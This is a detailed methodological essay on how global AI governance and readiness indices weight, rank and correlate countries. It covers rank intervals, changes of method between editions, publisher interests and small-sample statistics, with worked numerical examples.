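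Stanford's default weights are the median of the weights chosen by four senior team members. The four considered education and responsible AI important but gave them less weight because the data covered too few countries. Each weight therefore reflects both how important the team considered a topic and how well it could measure it, so a reader cannot tell which explains a low weight. Users can change the weights with sliders on Stanford's website.

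The OECD points out that equal weighting is still weighting, and that all weights are value judgements whatever method produces them. An index can also contain weights that nobody chose directly. GIRAI's five dimensions count equally, but the first has three policy indicators and the second has four. Gender equality therefore makes up 4% of the score before penalties (1/3 × 0.6 × 0.2), and human oversight of AI 3% (1/4 × 0.6 × 0.2). This difference comes from the number of indicators in each group, and Adeleke and colleagues do not argue that gender equality matters a third more than human oversight.

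### Stated weight and actual influence

A pillar's weight is also a poor guide to its effect on the ranking, which depends on both the weight and the spread of the scores. If every country scored 60 on a pillar with a weight of 50%, that pillar would have no effect on the order.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured this influence for six well-known indices. They ask how much the variance of the final score, meaning the square of its standard deviation, would shrink on average if one pillar were the same for everybody. When the pillars do not correlate with each other, the share belonging to pillar i is

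$$S_i = \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_h w_h^2\sigma_h^2}$$

where w is a pillar's weight, σ its standard deviation, and the sum at the bottom runs over all the pillars.

Their opening example is a university dean who gives publications, teaching and administration a weight of one third each. Publications have a variance of 7, and the other two have a variance of 1. The formula gives publications 7/9 of the influence, or 78%, and the others 1/9 each. Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 for the smaller shares, but this must be a slip, since the three shares must add up to 1.

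AGILE has the same structure, with four pillars that each count for a quarter of the total. Scores range from 9.2 to 94.2 for AI development and from 10.7 to 99.9 for governance instruments, while governance environment and governance effectiveness have much narrower spreads. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose the standard deviations were 20 for each wide pillar and 8 for each narrow one. The variances would be 400 and 64, so with equal weights each wide pillar would have a 43% share and each narrow one 7%. Development and instruments would together have 86% of the influence on the ranking, although their stated weight is 50%.

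AGILE's real averages by income group fit this pattern, because rich countries' whole lead comes from the two wide pillars.

Countries may differ more in their laws than in their governance environment, and an index should reflect that, but part of the spread comes from the scoring. Many of AGILE's instrument indicators are yes/no items scored 0 or 100, and Zeng and colleagues did not standardise the averages of indicators based on surveys and governance tools. Scores can therefore range from close to 0 for a country with few documents to close to 100 for a country with all of them.

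Overlap between pillars changes their influence too. Suppose the dean first gives all three measures the same variance, but teaching and administration correlate with each other at 0.7 and publications with neither. One way to divide the influence is the effective weight, from psychological testing,

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(y,\, w_ix_i)}{V(y)}$$

where y is the final score, V its variance, and cov the covariance, which is the average product of two measures' deviations from their averages. Publications now get 23%, and teaching and administration 39% each. The two related measures reinforce each other and crowd out the third. Effective weights always add up to 100%, but they can be negative, which is why Paruolo and colleagues prefer their own measure. When pillars overlap, though, the shares in their measure can add up to more than 1.

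A component's influence on a ranking can differ from its stated weight. In the Sustainable Society Index, two pillars had the same weight of 2/7, but holding one fixed would reduce the variance of the scores by 67% and holding the other fixed by only 9%, because some pillars correlated negatively. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but Paruolo and colleagues call them "little more than cosmetic". All four indicators had about the same influence because they correlated so strongly that each gave much the same ranking of countries.

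Compilers often can't fix this by adjusting the weights. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each part of five indices its stated importance, but four of the indices needed at least one negative weight, which would take points away from countries for doing better. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, diagnose the problem by separating the influence an indicator has by itself from the influence it has through its correlation with others. When nearly all of its influence comes through correlation, changing its weight may have very little effect.

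### GIRAI's robustness test

Recomputing a ranking many times directly tests how far it depends on such choices. A country's rank interval is the range of ranks it takes across reasonable versions of an index. For GIRAI, the auditors adapted a tool from the Joint Research Centre and produced 47 sets of rankings.

Forty-two of them come from combining seven scaling methods, three sets of weights and two kinds of average. The scaling methods include GIRAI's own, ordinary min-max, z-scores and percentile ranks. The weights are GIRAI's, equal weights or random weights within a set range, and the pillar averages are arithmetic or geometric.

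The other five sets work from comparisons instead of scores. Two order countries by their median or average rank across the indicators. Two more use the Borda count, in which the top country on an indicator gets 134 points, the next 133, and so on down to 0. The last uses the Copeland rule, which compares countries in pairs and gives each country the weights of the pillars on which it leads. With GIRAI's weights, country A in the earlier example would beat B by 0.9 to 0.1.

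Adeleke and colleagues report that under the linear models, 32.6% of the 135 countries shift by five places or fewer and 65.2% by ten or fewer. The other 47 countries move more than ten places. A linear model here is one whose scaling keeps the proportions between the original values, so a plot of raw against scaled data is a straight line.

The table shows some of the published intervals.

| Country | Published rank | Rank interval |
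|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| Argentina | 65 | 51 to 65 |
| Saudi Arabia | 67 | 67 to 81 |
| Kazakhstan | 70 | 69 to 71 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |

Ranks are most stable at the top and bottom, where countries do consistently well or badly. In the middle, a country's published rank can be close to one end of its interval across versions of the index. China could rise two places or fall thirty, while South Africa could fall two or rise twenty-nine. These versions differ only in scaling and weights, so it is probable that China's profile fits GIRAI's emphasis on policy unusually well and that South Africa's fits it badly.

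The published intervals are narrower than the full test would produce. They use only the 15 models that combine the five linear scaling methods with the three sets of weights and arithmetic averages. The auditors also removed each country's highest and lowest rank, leaving 13 ranks per country. The intervals in the published table give almost exactly the shares reported above, so the finding that about a third of countries move more than ten places also appears to be based on these narrower intervals.

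The intervals exclude the geometric averages, which moved ranks more than any other choice. Adeleke and colleagues explain that many countries score 0 on indicators from GIRAI's own survey, and that multiplying scores sharply lowers the results of countries with zeros or uneven profiles. They consider such profiles normal in a field as young as AI governance, and argue that the linear models give intervals that are easier to interpret and closer to GIRAI's own method.

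The point about zeros is fair, since a single 0 can make a country's overall score 0 regardless of its other scores. But the auditors had already reduced this effect by adding 50 to each pillar score before multiplying and subtracting 50 afterwards. In the example with equal weights, this gives C 53.4, A 50.3 and B 50, so A drops only to second place. Many readers also want to know about uneven profiles, such as a country with strict rules and little civil society scrutiny. The intervals are useful as a minimum estimate of how much ranks can change, since they assume that strengths can offset weaknesses.

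Removing one indicator at a time had small effects. After low-carbon electricity, the largest came from removing cultural and linguistic diversity, which shifted countries by a total of 30 places, and access to redress and remedy, which shifted them by 24. Each total averages about a fifth of a place per country. This is reassuring about single indicators but not about the ranking as a whole, because most indicators carry only a few per cent of the score, and changing the weights of whole pillars affects far more of the score at once.

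### Re-ranking Tortoise's countries

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test by outside researchers on the 2023 edition of Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which covered 62 countries. Tortoise gave research a weight of 0.26, commercial ventures 0.24, talent 0.15, development 0.14, infrastructure 0.11, operating environment 0.06 and government strategy 0.04.

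A small change in the weights, raising infrastructure to 0.12 and lowering operating environment to 0.05, was enough to make Canada and South Korea, in 5th and 6th place, swap positions.

Campello and colleagues then drew the seven weights at random many times and recorded how often each country outranked each of the others. Their new ranking placed one country above another if the first came out ahead in more than half of the draws. The United States and China stayed first and second. The United Kingdom fell from 4th to 7th, Germany rose from 8th to 5th, and Israel and Switzerland dropped out of the top ten.

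Completely random weights are a harsh test because some draws make government strategy far more important than research, which few people would defend. Campello and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance. The United Kingdom was 4th again, but Canada fell to 7th and South Korea to 9th. The United Kingdom's rank thus depends on roughly accepting Tortoise's order of importance, while Canada's and South Korea's depend on its exact weights.

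They also report a distance of about 0.3 between Tortoise's ranking and the random-weight ranking, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse. Read literally, this means that 30% of all pairs of countries appear in opposite orders in the two rankings, which seems high. A version of the index with only small corrections for overlap between pillars has a distance of 0.21, although its top ten differs from Tortoise's only by two swaps of neighbouring countries. The movements of individual countries are easier to check and probably the better evidence.

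Their data also have the overlap problem. Research correlates at 0.86 with commercial ventures, 0.85 with development and 0.76 with talent. It has the largest weight in the index, and these correlations probably make its influence larger than its weight.

### When a rank difference is safe to report

If one country scores higher than another on every pillar, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights, whether the average is arithmetic or geometric. None of the three invented countries leads another on every pillar, which is why their order was so easy to change.

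Without such a lead, a reader can work out the weights at which two countries tie. A scores 60 points higher than C on rules, 55 lower on enforcement and the same on conditions. On an arithmetic average, A therefore leads as long as 60 times the weight of rules exceeds 55 times the weight of enforcement. Anyone who thinks enforcement deserves at least 10% more weight than rules should put C first. Someone reporting the comparison could say that in one sentence, which would be more informative than the two ranks.

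Rank intervals help when pillar scores are unavailable. If two countries' intervals do not overlap, their order was the same in every version of the index used to compute them. Norway's first place in GIRAI is stable by this test, and so is China's lead over Ecuador, which ranks 96th with an interval of 87 to 96. If the intervals overlap, as China's and South Africa's do between 48 and 72, the order may or may not be stable, because one country could rank ahead in every version while both move up and down together. Settling this requires counting how often one country ranks above the other, as Campello and colleagues did.

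Two versions of a ranking can be highly correlated even when individual countries change position substantially. Compilers often quote Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. Suppose one of 40 countries falls from 20th to 30th and the ten below it each move up a place. The rank correlation between the old and new lists is still 0.99. In *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient, an extreme change of weights moved ten jurisdictions into different tiers, although the rank correlation was still 0.957.

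The same source treats the order within a tier as indicative only, because small score differences can be noise. That is a sensible rule for most indices. AGILE also divides countries into tiers, with scores above 60, from 50 to 60 and below 50, but a country at 59.9 is not meaningfully different from one at 60.1. It is safer to say that a country is "in the top ten under every weighting tested", or to give the interval, than to report a tier or a rank.

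An interval reflects only the choices that the testers varied, so it does not account for mistakes in the data or indicators that measure the wrong thing. For example, GIAIS counts Argentina's police unit as an AI safety institution, and recomputing the index with different weights would not correct that.

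## Why indices and editions disagree

A rank interval shows how much recomputing a single index can change a country's rank. The rank can change much more between different indices, or between one year's edition of an index and the next.

### Seven indices side by side

Levy Yeyati correlated countries' scores in seven indices. He began with the Oxford index, the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, Tortoise's Global AI Index, Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital policy in general. The ten pairs among these five have an average correlation of 0.47. Adding AGILE and the first edition of GIRAI makes 21 pairs and lowers the average to 0.33, so the eleven added pairs average only about 0.20.

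Correlations between pairs of indices vary widely. Oxford and the IMF correlate at 0.93 and Tortoise and Stanford at 0.88, but Tortoise and the OECD correlate at 0.05. GIRAI and Stanford correlate at −0.44, which would mean that countries with more active AI sectors tend to score worse on responsible AI.

The table gives the ranks of three countries on which the indices differ sharply.

| Index | Countries covered | Estonia | China | India |
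|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 83 | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| Stanford | 36 | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| Oxford | 188 | 21 | 23 | 45 |
| OECD Going Digital | 44 | 2 | 11 | 25 |
| IMF | 174 | 5 | 29 | 65 |
| AGILE | 40 | – | 1 | 34 |
| GIRAI, first edition | 138 | 6 | 32 | 25 |
| Gap between best and worst rank | | 30 | 31 | 61 |

The gap between a country's best and worst rank can mislead because the indices cover different numbers of countries. Estonia and China have almost the same gap, but China's ranks are much more consistent, since it is in the top quarter of every list. Estonia is 2nd of 44 in the OECD's list and 32nd of 36 in Stanford's. India's gap of 61 places is between 4th of 36 (Stanford) and 65th of 174 (IMF), but its relative position differs more between Stanford's list and AGILE's, where it is 34th of 40. Dividing each rank by the number of countries covered avoids most of this confusion.

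### Countries that appear twice

Levy Yeyati's study has data problems of its own. The notes to a chart comparing Latin America and the Caribbean with the rest of the world list the Oxford index's sample as 58 countries in the region and 306 elsewhere. That totals 364, but the world has fewer than 200 countries. The notes also list 274 for GIRAI, 88 for the OECD and 78 for AGILE.

Each of these four totals is either exactly double the number of countries he says the index covers or two short of double. For the OECD, he names five Latin American countries, counts ten observations, and explains that he repeated some entries "for robustness". Most likely, nearly every country is in the data twice. The totals for the IMF (308) and Tortoise (117) are also too high, but not by a factor of two.

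Repeating every country once leaves averages and correlations unchanged, because the top and bottom of each formula double. Repeating only some countries is more harmful. In the earlier example of five invented countries, r was 0.5. Entering only the fourth country twice raises it to 0.55, and entering only the fifth twice lowers it to 0.43. Repetition also makes results look more statistically significant than they are, because the second copy adds no new information.

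It is unclear whether the repeated entries were included in the seven-index correlations. Levy Yeyati writes in an appendix that he used a spreadsheet's correlation function on pairs of score columns, for the countries common to both indices. The function pairs values by row, so the result is wrong if a row holds Estonia in one column and Ethiopia in the other. He prints no table of correlations between the seven total scores, so readers can make only some checks, using the correlations he prints between parts of the indices, such as their infrastructure or governance scores.

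Correlations between component scores support the high figures reported for the indices. Oxford's infrastructure score correlates with the IMF's at 0.92, and their governance scores correlate at 0.85, so 0.93 for the totals is plausible. Tortoise's and Stanford's research scores correlate at 0.86. The reported average correlation of 0.58 among the innovation and research scores of six indices also matches the accompanying table.

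Levy Yeyati's correlations for GIRAI are hard to reconcile. He writes that it "barely correlates with the others", but in his own tables its governance score correlates at 0.79 with Oxford's and 0.78 with the IMF's, and its capacity score correlates at 0.82 with Oxford's infrastructure score. Total scores made from such closely correlated parts should not be nearly unrelated. The correlation of −0.44 with Stanford is also doubtful, because the United States has more than twice the Stanford score of any other country and ranked 5th of 138 in GIRAI, which pulls the correlation upwards. The five countries whose scores he prints give a correlation of +0.21, though five are too few to be conclusive.

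He also makes two smaller errors. He ranks the United States 17th in Stanford's tool although he gives it the highest score in the row, and he dates his Oxford data to 2023 although China's 23rd place comes from the 2024 edition. A version that the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026 repeats both averages.

The high correlations and the ranks of individual countries are safe to use, apart from that 17th place. The −0.44, and the average of 0.33 that includes it, are not safe to quote until someone recomputes them from a list with one row per country. The 0.47 is better supported, but it is an average of very different pairs. The main finding still holds, because the ranks alone show that the indices disagree.

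### Different subjects or poor measurement

Indices may disagree because they measure badly. If several scales give the same person very different weights, most of the scales must be wrong. Levy Yeyati leans toward this explanation when he describes indices that claim to assess the same thing but contradict each other.

The other reading is that the indices should differ because they measure different things. Stanford scores the strength of a country's AI sector, while GIRAI scores governance from a human-rights standpoint, so China can reasonably be 2nd in one and 32nd in the other. Levy Yeyati also takes this view near the end of his study, writing that the low correlations "aren't measurement failures".

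Comparing the parts of indices that claim to cover the same subject helps to explain why the indices disagree. Stanford's research score and the IMF's innovation score have similar labels but measure mostly different things, so their correlation of 0.02 need not mean that either is badly measured. Portulans Institute lists the components of each. Stanford mostly counts output, such as papers, patents and notable AI models, whereas the IMF combines research spending as a share of GDP with bank credit, tariffs and the free movement of capital.

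Indices also use "governance" to mean different things. AGILE's score for governance instruments correlates at 0.73 with Tortoise's score for government strategy, but at only 0.15 with Oxford's score for governance and ethics. AGILE and Tortoise score countries on AI strategies and similar official action, while Oxford's 2024 score drew heavily on general institutional conditions such as regulatory quality, cybersecurity and data protection law. Even within AGILE, the scores for governance environment and governance instruments correlate at −0.34, and the index averages the two.

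Much of the disagreement comes from differences in content that the labels hide, but some comes from the choice of countries. Oxford and the IMF have well over a hundred countries in common, from the richest to the poorest, while any pair that includes Stanford's tool has at most 36, most of them fairly advanced in AI. Correlations shrink when the countries resemble each other. Two indices that correlate at 0.7 worldwide will correlate at about 0.37 in a group whose scores on one of them vary only 40% as much. Levy Yeyati warns that coefficients from different samples are not directly comparable, which is also a reason not to average them.

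### Why strong agreement is ambiguous

The 0.93 correlation between the Oxford and IMF indices could mean that both measure AI readiness well, or it could come from the indicators they share. Both include government effectiveness, online public services, research spending and mobile phone subscriptions.

The effect of these four indicators alone is easy to estimate. Suppose that all indicators have equal weight and equal spread and are otherwise unrelated. An index with m indicators and another with n, of which k are the same, then correlate at

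$$r = \frac{k}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

The 2024 Oxford index has 40 indicators and the IMF's has 28, with four in common. If the indicators were equally weighted and otherwise unrelated, the correlation between the two indices would be 4/√1,120, or 0.12, so direct overlap explains little of the observed correlation of 0.93. The actual indicators are far from unrelated, however, because many of them rise with national income.

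Levy Yeyati's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the agreement between the Oxford and IMF scores could come from income. Oxford's innovation score correlates with GDP per person at 0.59 and the IMF's at 0.70. If income were the only link between the two scores, they would correlate at 0.59 × 0.70 = 0.41. They actually correlate at 0.75, so income could account for somewhat more than half of the agreement. The rest may come from real readiness for AI or from other things that well-run countries have in common.

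Scores on different subjects agree as well as scores on the same subject, which also suggests a common background factor. AGILE's score for AI development correlates at 0.84 with Oxford's innovation score and at 0.82 with its infrastructure score. When a government cites two indices in its favour, both may therefore reflect its country's national income.

### Oxford's change of method

Between 2024 and 2025, Oxford Insights changed its research question and went from 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars to 69 indicators in six unequally weighted pillars. Governments and newspapers still compared the two years' ranks. The table also shows the effect of the correction Oxford Insights published in January 2026.

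| Country | 2024 | 2025, first version | 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Ukraine | 54 | 40 | 41 |
| Cambodia | 145 | 118 | 118 |
| China | 23 | 6 | 8 |

Cruz, a reporter for the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, wrote that the Philippines had climbed seven places, with a total score of 57.76. A correction raised the country's governance score from 70.84 to 83.34 and its total to 60.51, making the rise thirteen places. The correction alone moved Vietnam from 57th to 45th.

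Digital State UA's *Ukraine Rises 14 Places in the Global AI Ranking*, on a Ukrainian government website, credits the rise to years of digital reform. AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) quotes a government press release that calls Cambodia's move "remarkable progress". Iida and colleagues also compare China's 8th place with its 23rd in 2024, and link the rise to growing evidence of China's capabilities. All three explanations may be partly right, but none takes the new method into account.

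The longer list of countries had little effect on Cambodia's rank. According to *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California, Los Angeles website, the 2024 edition left out seven countries for lack of data. The 2025 edition includes all seven, and of these only Monaco, in 105th place, ranks above Cambodia.

Compilers can separate real change from a change of method by applying the old method to the new data. Suppose the old method averages a country's scores for policy and technology, and the new method adds a third pillar for adoption. Between 2024 and 2025, policy rises from 40 to 50, technology stays at 60 and adoption rises from 84 to 90.

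| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 data | 50 | 61.3 |
| 2025 data | 55 | 66.7 |

The country's published score rises from 50 to 66.7 between the two editions. Reading down either column shows that the country improved by only about 5 points, and reading across either row shows that the new method added more than 11. Compilers have to repeat this comparison for every country to get ranks, because a country whose score stays the same can also lose places when others improve.

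Scoring the new edition with the old method is usually easier than scoring past editions with the new method. An outsider would need 2025 values for Oxford's 40 old indicators, and many of these, such as internet access and research spending, come from regular international statistics. Scoring past editions with the new method requires past values for the new indicators, which may not have been collected at the time. If neither is possible, the honest course is to start a new series and drop the comparison with earlier ranks.

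### The United States and China in AGILE

AGILE's method also changed between editions. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first edition, which scored 14 countries on 39 indicators. The 2025 edition covers 40 countries and 43 indicators, and uses more than 20 additional data sources and new rules for missing values.

The larger group of countries matters because AGILE scores each country against the group average. Suppose two leading countries have raw values of 100 and 80 on an indicator. In a group with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, they score 100 and 75. If weaker countries join and the average falls to 50 while the standard deviation stays the same, the formula gives them 112.5 and 87.5, and the compilers cap the higher score at 100. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 12.5, although neither country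 has changed. If gaps shrink on some indicators but not others, two countries with close totals can swap places.

The United States and China have very close total scores. *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, which relays a China Daily report, gives first-edition scores of 68.5 for China and just above 70 for the United States. In the 2025 edition, China scored 70.1 and the United States 69.9, so China took first place by 0.2 points although the American score hardly changed.

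Zeng and colleagues write that the repeal of the 2023 executive order left the United States with general AI legislation only in preparation, which would cut its score on that indicator from 100 to 50. Legislation has three indicators and is one of seven dimensions in one of four pillars, so this would lower the total score by 50 / (3 × 7 × 4), or about 0.6 points, which is three times the gap between the two countries.

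But in the scoring rules at the back of the same report, Zeng and colleagues use the United States as an example of a country that scores 100 because it has general AI laws both in force and in preparation. One of the two passages must be wrong or out of date. If the United States scored 100, the repeal can't explain its fall through this indicator. If it scored 50, a single judgement about what counts as a general AI law put China first.

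Stanford's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* puts the United States well ahead of China for 2023, with a score of 70.06 to 40.17, and reports private AI investment of $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. It also describes the American stance on AI regulation as proactive, because the country had passed 23 AI-related laws since 2017. Counting laws and judging the direction of policy can lead to opposite conclusions about the same country.

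### How GIRAI compares its editions

Adeleke and colleagues do not compare overall GIRAI scores between the 2024 and 2026 editions, because differences may reflect changes in the method as well as in the countries. They match 14 of the new indicators to topics in the first edition and compare only a few facts about each, such as whether a country has a policy framework, what type it is and whether it is binding. Where a definition changed substantially, they reclassify the old evidence under the new one. For example, they split the evidence from a single labour topic between indicators for worker protection and reskilling.

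Applying the new definitions to the old evidence gives more trustworthy results than comparing ranks, but the results still need careful reading. According to African Wireless Communications (2026), the average number of topics covered by frameworks rose by 88% in countries of the Global South, from 2.5 to 4.7, and by 35% in the Global North, from 8.2 to 11.1. The gap between them grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4, although the South's higher percentage growth could be read as catching up. Of the cases in the South, 78% are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North.

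### Who publishes the scores

Chinese public bodies, including Beijing's science and technology commission, funded AGILE, so readers may reasonably be wary when it puts China first. But the funding alone is weak evidence of bias, since the earlier edition put the United States first. The tool that puts the United States far ahead also comes from an American university. A more useful test is whether the ranking changes without the scores that depend on the publisher's judgement, such as the one for American AI laws.

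The chief executive of Oxford Insights writes in the 2025 report that her team has supported many governments in their work on AI. The firm therefore scores governments that are, or could become, its clients. It invites countries to submit evidence for the 2026 edition, which can fill gaps in the data but favours governments with staff to spare. *Data Critique* notes that the 2024 report names no funders. GIRAI's compilers did not let governments choose whether to be included in the index, and they log every revision that researchers and reviewers make.

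Critics of existing indices can have interests too. Levy Yeyati is affiliated with the Inter-American Development Bank and proposes a new index that the bank would help pilot in Latin America. His case for the new index depends on the existing ones being inadequate.

The World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked about 190 economies by how easy it was to run a company, shows how a publisher's interests can distort a ranking. The Bank ended the series in September 2021, after the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions for the Bank's board. WilmerHale found that staff, under pressure from the Bank's senior leadership, had changed China's data so that the country ranked 78th in the 2018 edition instead of 85th. At the time, the Bank was seeking its members' support for a capital increase. WilmerHale also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data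 in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when the 2018 edition was being prepared, rejected the findings about her.

There is no evidence that the publishers of AI indices have done anything similar. But Doing Business was a long-established series from a large institution with a published method, and outsiders could hardly have spotted the change to China's rank, especially since the altered rank of 78th matched the previous edition's. The irregularities came to light because the Bank's own staff reported them.

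## Correlations drawn from a few dozen countries

Most comparisons in AI governance use a cross-section, meaning data on different countries at one point in time, and often include 40 or fewer countries. With so few, chance alone can produce a correlation that looks like a real relationship, even when the scores are accurate.

### The range around a correlation

A confidence interval shows how precisely the data pin down a correlation. Over many samples, 95% of the intervals that an analyst calculates at the 95% level will contain the true value. The usual method for r comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It first converts r to a scale on which chance errors follow a bell curve more closely:

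$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On this scale the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of countries. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of z, and the last step converts both ends back:

$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

Suppose r is 0.3 across 40 countries. Then Fisher's z is 0.310, its standard error is 1/√37 = 0.164, and the 95% interval on the z scale runs from −0.013 to 0.632. Converted back to r, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.56. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship and with one that accounts for almost a third of the variation (0.56² = 0.31).

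A correlation is significant at the 5% level if chance would produce one at least as far from zero less than 5% of the time when the true correlation is zero. The smallest significant r is

$$r_{min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+n-2}}$$

where t is a standard threshold close to 2 (2.02 for 40 countries). The table applies both formulas to the sizes of real AI datasets, including the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

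| Countries | Example | 95% interval if r = 0.3 | Smallest significant r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | AGILE, first edition | −0.27 to 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 24 | World Internet Conference | −0.12 to 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 40 | AGILE 2025, GIAIS | −0.01 to 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 135 | GIRAI | 0.14 to 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 195 | Oxford index | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.14 |

Small samples also tend to inflate the correlations that reach statistical significance. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 40 countries will get a significant result a little less than half the time, and every significant result will be 0.31 or higher.

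A non-significant result is just as easy to misread. *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)* (Hung, 2026) scored 24 countries on their use of farm animals, their governance and their research on AI and farm automation. Hung compared these scores with the grades that the campaign group World Animal Protection gives to national laws, found a non-significant rank correlation of −0.26, and concluded that the two do not measure the same quantity. Fisher's method gives an interval of roughly −0.60 to 0.16, so the correlation by itself cannot rule out fairly strong agreement. Hung's better argument is that the grades cover only law, while the index also counts how many animals a country uses.

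### The pull of the United States and China

These formulas assume that no country lies very far from the rest, which is rarely true of AI output. Zeng and colleagues report that the United States and China together account for about 60% of the AI publications, active AI researchers and large AI systems in the 40 countries they studied. The average for these two countries is more than 25 times the average for the other 38.

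A few extreme countries can create a correlation that is absent among the rest. For example, 38 countries might have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on two measures, with no correlation between them, while two more countries score 5 on both. The average across all 40 is then 0.25 on each measure. The products of the deviations add up to 47.5 and the squared deviations to 85.5 on each measure, so r = 47.5/85.5 = 0.56. Fisher's z-transformation gives a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.74, which excludes zero.

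Rank correlation is one of three common ways to deal with extreme cases. It uses only the order of the countries, so the two giants are one place apart and the next country is one place below them, however large the real gaps. In this example the correlation falls to 0.14, well short of statistical significance.

Logarithms keep some of that information. They turn equal ratios into equal distances, so going from 10 papers to 100 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Suppose one standard deviation among the 38 ordinary countries corresponds to a threefold difference in output. A country with 27 times the typical output is then three standard deviations above the mean, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If both giants are that far above the mean on both measures, r is 0.31, right at the edge of significance.

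An analyst who runs the data with and without logarithms can pick the version with the better result. Hung avoids this by following a stated rule, taking the logarithm of a variable only if it is strongly skewed and the logarithm brings the skew below a set limit. Three of the 12 variables met both conditions, including the intensity of AI research.

A leave-one-out check recalculates the correlation with each country removed in turn. This works well for a single extreme case but can fail when there are two. Removing one giant from the example leaves r at 0.39, which is still significant, so an analyst could wrongly report that no single country drives the result. Removing both brings r to zero. With 40 countries there are only 780 pairs, and a computer can check them all in seconds.

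Leaving countries out can also test a prediction. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) estimate which work tasks current technology could automate in each country and whether AI is central to doing so. They then predict firms' reported AI use in each of 23 countries from a model fitted without that country. Adding their AI scores made the prediction more accurate in 19 of the 23, so one or two extreme countries probably don't explain the improvement.

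It is fairer to report the correlation with and without the United States and China than to drop them without saying so, since their data are not errors. If the correlation disappears without them, it depends on those two countries and provides little evidence about what a country like Chile or Poland could expect.

### One law, fifteen countries

A sample of 40 countries can also contain much less information than 40 separate cases. Zeng and colleagues count 14 EU members and Norway as enforcing a comprehensive AI law, and in all 15 cases the law is the EU's AI Act. Under their scoring rules, a member state with no bill of its own gets 0 points while a regional law is in draft and 100 once it is in force. One decision by the EU's institutions can therefore raise 15 scores at once.

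The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that a set of related observations is equivalent to. For the question of why countries adopt comprehensive AI laws, the 15 EU countries in a sample of 40 count as one observation, because the EU made a single decision. Adding the other 25 countries gives 26 observations, which raises the smallest significant r from 0.31 to 0.39. This threshold assumes the analyst enters the EU only once. An ordinary correlation across all 40 rows gives the EU's decision 15 times the weight of Japan's.

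For a correlation between AI laws and something else, such as AI investment, the loss depends on whether the 15 countries also resemble each other on the other measure. A group of m related countries is worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

observations, where ρx and ρy measure how alike the countries are on each of the two measures, from 0 (no more alike than any other countries) to 1 (identical). The law is identical, so ρx is 1. If investment has no resemblance within the group, the 15 countries still count as 15. If ρy is only 0.1, they are worth about 6, and if it is 0.5, they are worth about 2. EU members share a market, a large body of other law and similar income levels, so a value near zero is unlikely for most measures.

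Weinberg (2016), in *European Union Member States in Cross-National Analyses*, warns against mixing countries that make their own policy with countries that have handed the decision to a supranational body, and gives the example of trade policy, which the EU sets for its members. AI law now has the same problem. A study of whether left-wing or right-wing governments regulate AI more strictly would attribute a law shared by all EU members to each member's own government.

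Indexes handle the EU in different ways. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) takes the higher of a country's domestic and supranational scores, so no member state gets credit twice for the same law, but that law still raises every member's score. *The Sentience Readiness Index* has separate rows for the EU and ten of its members, so EU law affects 11 of its 31 rows. The simplest check is to rerun the correlation with the EU as a single row and see how much it changes.

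### Galton's problem

The AI Act is an unusually clear example of a much older problem. In the 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had inherited or copied their customs from a common source. Social scientists still call this lack of independence between societies Galton's problem.

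In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) distinguish two sources of dependence between countries. Neighbouring countries share climates and exchange ideas. Countries with common ancestry can also be alike when far apart, as Tonga and Tuvalu are across more than 1,500 kilometres of ocean. Geographic proximity and common ancestry often accounted for more than half of the variation between countries across eight measures of economic development and cultural values.

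Claessens and colleagues then checked 100 highly cited cross-national studies. Among the 50 on economic development, 42% made at least one attempt to control for dependence, compared with 8% of the 50 on cultural values. Of the 4,308 analyses in these articles, an estimated 5% of those on development and 1% of those on values included any such control. Studies in more prestigious journals were, if anything, less likely to include one.

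To find out how much this matters, they simulated data for 236 nations in which two measures had no causal link but each was similar among neighbours. A sound test should find a significant relationship in about 5% of such datasets. When location explained 80% of the variation in both measures, ordinary regression found a significant relationship in up to 77% of datasets. The false results appeared when both measures depended at least moderately on location, which is why resemblance on the second measure matters so much in the EU example.

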